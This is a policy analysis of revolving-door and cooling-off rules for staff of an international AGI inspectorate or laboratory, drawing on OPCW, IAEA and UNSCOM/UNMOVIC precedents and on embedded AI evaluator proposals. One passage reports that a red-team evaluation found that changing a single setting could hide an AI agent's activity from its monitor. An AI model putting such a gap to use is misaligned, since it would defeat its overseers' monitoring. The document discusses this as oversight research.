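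The OPCW's member states have had to keep making exceptions. They allowed some longer contracts in 2003 and revised that decision in 2006. The OPCW (2011) changed it again, as a "one-time measure" that set no precedent. Further exceptions followed in the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) and *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), both of which cite the need to keep expertise in chemical weapons. A decision by the OPCW (2023) also lets the director-general extend the contracts of up to ten people by one year at a time, for at most three years.

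In 2023 most states also supported changes to the tenure rules, but they could not agree on letting former staff return more generally. Some feared that this would further disadvantage regions with few staff, presumably because many of those returning would come from countries that already had many staff. The states compromised two years later. The OPCW (2025) allows up to 20 former staff at a time to hold such posts again, normally after a break of at least three years. Each can return only once, for another seven years, and the organisation's executive council will review the arrangement in 2027.

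Tenure limits break up long relationships between officials and companies, but they also send more people through the revolving door, because almost every specialist will soon need another job. The UN Joint Inspection Unit reports that the IAEA's ethics adviser considers the seven-year limit when staff ask to attend outside events, including conferences run by private companies, because staff have to remain employable. The contacts that make them employable may be with the same suppliers that the two-year rule stops them from joining. If their home government is their most likely next employer, the limit may also make them more anxious to please it.

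People who check their own organisation may be tempted to write a gentle report in the hope of another post there, and limits on their employment can also remove that temptation. The UN's population agency gives its heads of evaluation and of audit and investigation fixed terms, then bars them from working for the agency again in any role. But the UN Joint Inspection Unit (2021) found that many UN organisations had not set such limits for their heads of ethics.

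### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

The UN's two weapons commissions in Iraq employed their staff differently. The Security Council set up the first, UNSCOM, in 1991 after the Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments seconded almost all its staff and paid their salaries. UNMOVIC, which replaced it in December 1999, employed its staff directly.

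| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Mostly the governments that lent the staff | The UN, on fixed-term or short-term contracts |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors; others learned on the job | Several weeks for every inspector |
| Equipment | Largely borrowed from governments | Mostly bought by the commission |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi funds, then a share of Iraq's oil sales from 1996 | A share of Iraq's oil sales |

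Secondment let UNSCOM start quickly. Its first inspectors were in Iraq within two months, and governments sent many of their best people. UNSCOM destroyed or disabled 48 Scud missiles and 690 tonnes of chemical agents, according to British figures cited in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (Hatt, 2001), a paper by a former British member of its advisory board. In all, UNSCOM destroyed more than the wartime bombing had. Its first chairman, Rolf Ekéus, later called it arguably the most successful inspection regime in the history of disarmament (Iraq Inquiry, *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*).

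But these inspectors owed their careers to governments that had other reasons to want information about Iraq. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes a strong perception that the United States, and perhaps to a lesser degree Britain, had compromised UNSCOM's independence. Iraq claimed that UNSCOM cared more about gathering intelligence than about disarmament. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, writes that Iraq used such allegations as an excuse to expel first the American inspectors and then all of UNSCOM's staff. Iraq was hiding weapons programmes, so it had reason to obstruct inspectors whoever paid them, but the staffing arrangement made its complaint easier to believe.

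Borrowed staff also caused practical problems. Over time, governments tended to offer less experienced people. The same inspectors were not always available for a return visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about sites and officials their predecessors already knew.

UNMOVIC responded by hiring people directly and keeping a core staff at headquarters. It could also call up trained inspectors from a roster covering more than 50 countries, on short contracts. By its own estimate, it kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. Such people were hard to replace, because few people had ever mass-produced chemical or biological weapons, and those who had came from very few countries. When inspections began in 2002, the teams in Iraq and the analysts in New York competed for the same experienced people.

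UNMOVIC still concluded that an inspection body should recruit its own staff, because even the best seconded expert appears to owe loyalty to a government first. UNMOVIC's inspections lasted only until the 2003 war, too short a time to show whether direct employment would have kept a hostile government cooperating for longer. Most of the expertise the commission had rebuilt was lost when it later closed, according to its former spokesman Ewen Buchanan in The Herald.

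The UN now uses an arrangement between the two. Under the terms in *Secondment from government service*, the UN appoints and pays a seconded official, who must follow its rules. The official keeps the right to a job, promotion and a pension at home, so their career still depends on the government, much as Japanese education officials on loan to universities still had to consider their ministry. The UN, the government and the official sign an agreement to deal with this conflict of interest. Hatt thought it best for an inspection body to pay its intelligence analysts itself. He also advised its leaders to assume that the analysts would stay in touch with their home agencies, which could be a useful source of new information.

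## What staffing rules should an international AGI body adopt?

The staffing rules should depend on whether the body builds AGI itself, licenses or inspects the companies that build it, or only writes standards for them.

A body that built AGI would have to buy chips, data centres and engineering from a few large suppliers, so its buyers would face the same temptations as Ruth did with her coastal radar. Its researchers would be a greater worry, because they would know how to train one of the most capable systems in the world, and companies and governments outside the project would pay a great deal for that knowledge.

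An inspectorate would decide whether a company could release its newest model, and its staff would see the secrets of several competitors. An inspector who hoped to work for one of these companies might approve its model even if it was unsafe. She might also hold up a rival's safe model, which could help the company because it has so few competitors.

A standards office would be less exposed, because its staff would need to know few secrets and many governments and companies would read its drafts. The main danger is that a staff member steers a standard towards methods a future employer already uses.

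### What current plans say about staff

Recent American plans mostly concern inspection and are national or voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes legislation based on five principles (Amodei, 2026). One is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with the kind of access its employees have. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety, but his summary of that plan does not include a joint inspectorate.

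*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. The paper does not discuss the evaluators' later jobs, but the restrictions on those jobs would depend heavily on who employed the evaluators. Government evaluators would presumably come under the existing federal limits on what officials do after leaving, while a private verifier's staff would face such limits only if the new law or their contracts imposed them.

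An international inspectorate would have the same choice between employing inspectors and accrediting private firms. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) comments on an American plan to make developers pass an assessment before release. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers, but warns that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep up with new models. Staffing rules that left posts empty would therefore weaken inspections.

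In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it began giving employee-like access in October to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this gives less access than the company's chief executive had pledged.

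The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research groups, asks in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that AI companies neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them, and that the two have no other significant business together. It also asks that no payment depend on the findings. An evaluator's employer could meet all these conditions even if the evaluator hoped for a job at the company being evaluated.

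The forum's longer standard, AEF-1, includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this question misses people who have just left a company or have an offer from one. In one example, an evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the correct answer on the checklist was still "No". In another, someone who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. Neither example shows that anyone softened a finding, but scientific journals have stricter rules. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

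Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest making evaluators wait before they take a job with a company they have assessed or with one of its rivals. Evaluators could also rotate between reviews and disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. The paper cites an American law that makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from banks they have supervised. The paper's suggestions are for evaluators hosted by companies, so an international body would have to adapt them.

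### What makes AI different

The pool of qualified people is very small, so Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past ties to a leading developer would be impractical and undesirable. Evaluation groups also draw on the same people. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator, and that the head of a third group once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Demand is also rising because, as Hashim and colleagues report, the White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

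Suppose Ruth now inspects models for the international body. A rule against joining the developer she inspected or any of its direct competitors would bar her from every leading company in her field. Some French officials have the same problem, but they can often find work in a neighbouring industry at similar pay. An AI specialist who changed industries would probably take a much larger pay cut.

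Waiting to take a job can cost more when the pay is in shares. Suppose a company offers Ruth shares worth $1 million on the day she joins, and the share price doubles while she waits a year. Had she joined at once, her shares would now be worth $2 million, so the delay has cost her half of what she could have had, compared with 5 per cent a year in the earlier calculation for the radar job. A waiting period could therefore deter favours better in AI than in defence. But share prices also fall, and a company that wanted to reward her could offer a larger grant.

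Some of what she knows would go out of date within months. In March 2026 a METR evaluator spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitor. Knowledge of such a flaw loses most of its value once the company fixes it. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to report at least quarterly, partly because companies change these systems often.

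Other secrets last longer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A better training method stays valuable until rivals discover it. The weights of a dangerous model, the numbers learned in training and needed to run it, stay sensitive as long as someone could misuse the model. Inspectors may also learn things by accident, from an overheard conversation or a screen, so nobody can list exactly what they know when they leave.

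An international body would probably borrow staff too. AI companies could lend engineers and intelligence services could lend analysts, and both would expect them back. Ordinary cooling-off rules are designed for people who leave one employer and look for another, but people on secondment have agreed from the start to return to their old employer.

### A possible set of rules

None of the plans above contains a full staffing code for an international body, so most of the rules in the next table are inferences from how other institutions' rules have worked.

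| Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Cover everyone with influence or secrets, including consultants and secondees | Inference from gaps in the UN's rules |
| Set different waiting periods for different roles | Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for evaluators; the variation by role is an inference |
| Let an outside panel approve jobs | Inference from Britain, France and the EU |
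| Give no exemption to military or intelligence staff | Inference from Britain, France and the Iraq inspections |
| Make staff sell shares in AI companies | Anthropic opposes evaluators holding shares in the company they evaluate; the wider ban is an inference |
| Ban job talks while in post | Inference from American and Japanese rules |
| Pay people while they wait | Inference from what waiting costs them |
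| Put duties on employers | Inference from UNICEF's supplier contracts |
| Publish decisions with reasons | Inference from Britain and France |
| Make member states punish serious breaches | Inference from French law |

### Who should wait, and for how long?

The restrictions on each person should depend on what they can see and influence, whatever their job title or type of contract. The UN's procurement rules, for example, may not cover outside consultants. At an AGI laboratory, a temporary systems administrator might have access to secrets that the head of policy never sees. But if everyone faced the longest cooling-off period, the body would lose translators and accountants for no benefit. The next table lists suggested cooling-off periods by role.

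| Role | Waiting period | Lobbying ban |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of the body, and others who decide on licences or large contracts | Two years for any leading AI developer or major supplier | Two years |
| Inspectors | One year for developers they inspected and direct competitors | Two years |
| Researchers who know the body's training methods or can reach its model weights | One year for any outside developer | One year |
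| Buyers | Two years for companies they dealt with | Two years |
| Standards staff | None | One year |
| Support staff without access to secrets | None | None |

The one-year period for inspectors follows the American rule for bank examiners, and the two-year period for buyers follows the practice of UNICEF and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The lengths of the other periods are judgements. All staff would also have a lasting duty to protect secrets.

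The waiting period should start on the day a person last had access to the relevant secrets or dealings, as the French period starts with the last relevant act. If Ruth spent her last six months training recruits, she would then have only six months left to wait when she resigned. A friendly manager might backdate her transfer, so the body should take the date from its access logs.

No single cooling-off period will suit every secret. A year is longer than necessary for a flaw that the company has already fixed, and may be too short for a training method. A company could also keep a promised job open for a year. The body therefore needs to check officials' decisions as well as the jobs they take later. Charnock and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each plant. They suggest that co-workers based outside the company could periodically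 review an embedded evaluator's findings. Kalmenovitz and colleagues similarly conclude that officials find it harder to escape someone who checks their decisions than to plan around a cooling-off rule.

Rotation also makes it harder for an inspector to build a private understanding with one company. But it has a serious drawback in AI, where inspectors may need to know a company's systems well to find problems. METR considered the monitoring flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. If inspectors moved every few months, they might leave just as they became useful. The body could instead replace half of a team each year, so that somebody always knows the systems.

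De Chiara and Schwarz would make only lenient officials wait before joining industry, but that could backfire in an inspectorate. If an inspector faced a long wait after approving a model and none after blocking it, she would have a reason to block a safe one. She could also block a model to help a rival company that wanted to hire her.

### An outside panel

A panel from outside the body should make binding decisions on whether senior staff, inspectors, buyers and researchers with access to secrets may take new jobs. At the European Defence Agency and in many British ministries, officials have made these decisions about their own former colleagues. The panel's members could serve single terms that nobody can cut short, as at France's HATVP. The panel could exclude most former officials, as Japan's Re-employment Surveillance Commission does, and should exclude anyone who has recently worked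 for an AI company.

The panel should have a short deadline, perhaps 20 working days, because an honest applicant may lose a job if the panel takes too long. If the panel misses the deadline, the body should pay the applicant until the panel decides, rather than let the application succeed by default, as it can in the EU.

Governments might fight over seats on such a panel, or use it to keep foreign experts away from their rivals. Governments already have some say over international inspectors. Charnock and colleagues note that states must consent to each inspector the IAEA assigns to them, partly to protect industrial secrets. Published criteria and a right of appeal to an administrative tribunal would limit political refusals, but a powerful government could still pressure panel members from its own country. An ethics officer could decide cases at a standards office, where the stakes are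 lower.

### Soldiers, spies and engineers on loan

Military and intelligence secondees should face the same panel as everyone else. In Britain and France, defence ministers decide whether senior officers can join contractors. An AGI body would repeat this weakness in every member state if it let governments clear their own people. The body should also pay secondees itself, because the UN's inspectors in Iraq lost credibility when governments paid them.

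Intelligence services might respond by refusing to lend anyone. This would seriously hurt an inspectorate trying to find a secret data centre, since these services have the satellites and informants. The body could let a few panel members with security clearance handle classified cases and keep the secondees' names out of public records. But it should not let a government hide a secondee's real employer from the panel. A service that still refused to lend staff could share its findings instead.

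A waiting period cannot stop a seconded analyst from returning to an intelligence service, so safeguards have to apply during the secondment. An American analyst should not decide alone whether an American or a Chinese company passes. Inspectors could work in pairs from different countries, and seconded analysts could study evidence of hidden activity without seeing companies' training methods.

People on loan from companies need different limits. An inspectorate should not accept them, because they would return to the firm they had inspected or to its rival. A laboratory could use them if they took no part in buying from their employer, though it might have to accept that they would take some methods back with them. In a standards office, company engineers may know best whether a test works. Bak-Coleman describes a rule of two American heart associations that would suit such an office. A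 panel member with ties to the maker of a drug or device, or to a competitor, may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations those ties affect.

### Shares and job talks

Staff who make or influence decisions should sell their shares in AI companies before they start. A waiting period does little to prevent a conflict of interest when a staff member still owns shares in her former employer, since she can profit from a lenient decision without returning to work there.

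The ban should cover shares in competitors, because an inspector who owns shares in one company can profit by delaying another. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require disclosure if Anthropic still held the stake but would not forbid the arrangement. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The rule should also apply to partners and dependent children; otherwise Ruth could pass her shares to her husband. Broad investment funds could be exempt.

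This rule might shut out some of the best candidates. Engineers at private companies often cannot sell their shares freely, and some would lose shares they had not yet earned if they resigned. A body that required an immediate sale might recruit mainly people who had never worked at a leading developer. It could instead give new staff a fixed period to sell and keep them off decisions about any AI company until they have sold. Meanwhile, they could work on training or on tests that every company has to take. Handing the shares to a trustee would not be enough, because Ruth would still know she owned them.

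Staff should also not discuss jobs with any company their work affects. Nobody established when Airbus first spoke to the former head of the European Defence Agency about a job. Bak-Coleman's example from METR suggests that the same uncertainty can arise during an AI evaluation. A company could also disrupt an awkward inspection by offering the inspector a job. If a company approached Ruth, she should have to report the approach within a day or so and refuse to discuss the job. Her manager could then check her recent work on that company.

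Most people would object to resigning before they know where they will work next. The problem would be worse under a tenure limit, such as the seven-year rules at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, because everyone would know when an inspector needed a job. One solution is to let staff look for work and negotiate during a waiting period on full pay, after they have given notice and lost access to company secrets. Some would still drop hints earlier, and no rule can prevent private conversations. But formal offers would come later, and companies would have less reason to make one during an inspection.

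### What would it cost to pay people to wait?

An unpaid year would keep out people without savings and tempt others to break the rules. Suppose an inspectorate has 200 staff in posts that carry a waiting period, and one in five leaves each year. The annual cost is:

number of staff × share leaving each year × length of the wait in years × yearly pay

Pay for AI specialists varies widely and can be hard to value when it includes shares, so the next table uses three assumed pay levels. It also assumes that all 40 leavers wait the full period.

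| Yearly pay while waiting | Six-month wait | One-year wait | Two-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $5 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $500,000 | $10 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| $1 million | $20 million | $40 million | $80 million |

At $500,000 each, the 200 staff cost $100 million a year, and a one-year cooling-off period on full pay would add a fifth, or $20 million. If half the leavers went to universities, governments or other employers outside the restriction, the extra cost would fall to $10 million. Five developers could cover the $20 million by paying $4 million each in licence fees. The fees would have to be compulsory, because otherwise a company could threaten to stop paying after a harsh report.

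The loss of expertise may be a bigger problem than the expense. With a one-year wait, about 40 specialists would be at home at any time while the inspectorate struggled to fill its 200 posts. If each spent half the year working at the body, training recruits or designing tests that used no company secrets, only about 20 would be at home at any time. Former inspectors could also teach at universities during the wait.

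Full pay would not replace everything they gave up. If Ruth earned $500,000 a year at the inspectorate and a company offered her $2 million, a one-year wait would still cost her $1.5 million. People who care most about money would probably avoid the inspectorate anyway. But Fisman and colleagues found that moderates were the most likely to be put off state politics by rules on later jobs. An inspectorate might similarly end up with many people who have strong views about AI, and companies and sceptical governments would say so whenever they disliked a finding.

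### Duties for employers

An inspectorate that issues licences could forbid licensed companies from hiring its former staff without the panel's approval. It could also require them to report any job talks with its current staff. Companies have the lawyers and personnel records to comply, and they could lose their licences if they didn't. UNICEF has made companies ineligible for contracts because they hired its former staff too soon. A body that built AGI could put similar terms in its supply contracts. If companies hosted evaluators voluntarily, the access agreement could include the same terms.

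A standards office would have no licence or contract to withdraw, so it would depend on governments to act. In the United States, the proposed SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties for companies that break its rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A government could use similar penalties against a company that hired an evaluator too early, if the law made that a violation.

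The threat of exclusion would be weak if the body depended on the company. A laboratory that got most of its chips from one supplier would be unlikely to stop buying from it over a single improper hire. Fines that rise with the seniority of the person hired would be more credible. Companies in countries outside the agreement would escape any penalty, and one of them might be the employer that most wanted an inspector's secrets.

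### Publication and penalties

When a senior staff member or inspector starts a new job, the panel should publish its decision on the move, including the person's old role, the new employer, any conditions and the reasons. Readers need the reasons to compare decisions, but the British defence ministry's quarterly lists omit them. Former colleagues should also see the conditions, as they do at the French Treasury, because they are the people a leaver would call.

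A public list of people who had recently seen several developers' training methods could help foreign intelligence services as well as journalists. For the most sensitive posts, the panel could publish only totals. When it withheld its reasons, it could still tell outsiders that something was missing. It could follow the example of METR, which was free to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

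The body could hold back part of each year's salary until the waiting period ended, and stop paying anyone who started a job before then. Neither step would require a court case. But a company that wanted a valuable secret could easily reimburse the person. The body's founding treaty should therefore require member states to make serious breaches a crime. In France, former soldiers who held sensitive posts can already face up to five years in prison if they take foreign defence work without declaring it.

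Criminal penalties could deter recruits, especially if the offence were vague. The treaty should criminalise only disclosing protected secrets and knowingly joining an employer the panel had refused to approve. Enforcement would still depend on the country where the former official lived. Its government might decide not to prosecute if she had brought the country's leading company a better way to train models.

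For the most valuable secrets, limiting access is safer than relying on penalties. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators enough access to reach their own conclusions, but they describe ways to keep material inside the company, such as company-managed devices and restrictions on copies. Tighter controls could make it harder to follow up an unexpected finding. An inspectorate would have to accept some risk of theft, because inspectors who saw no valuable secrets would probably miss the most serious dangers.
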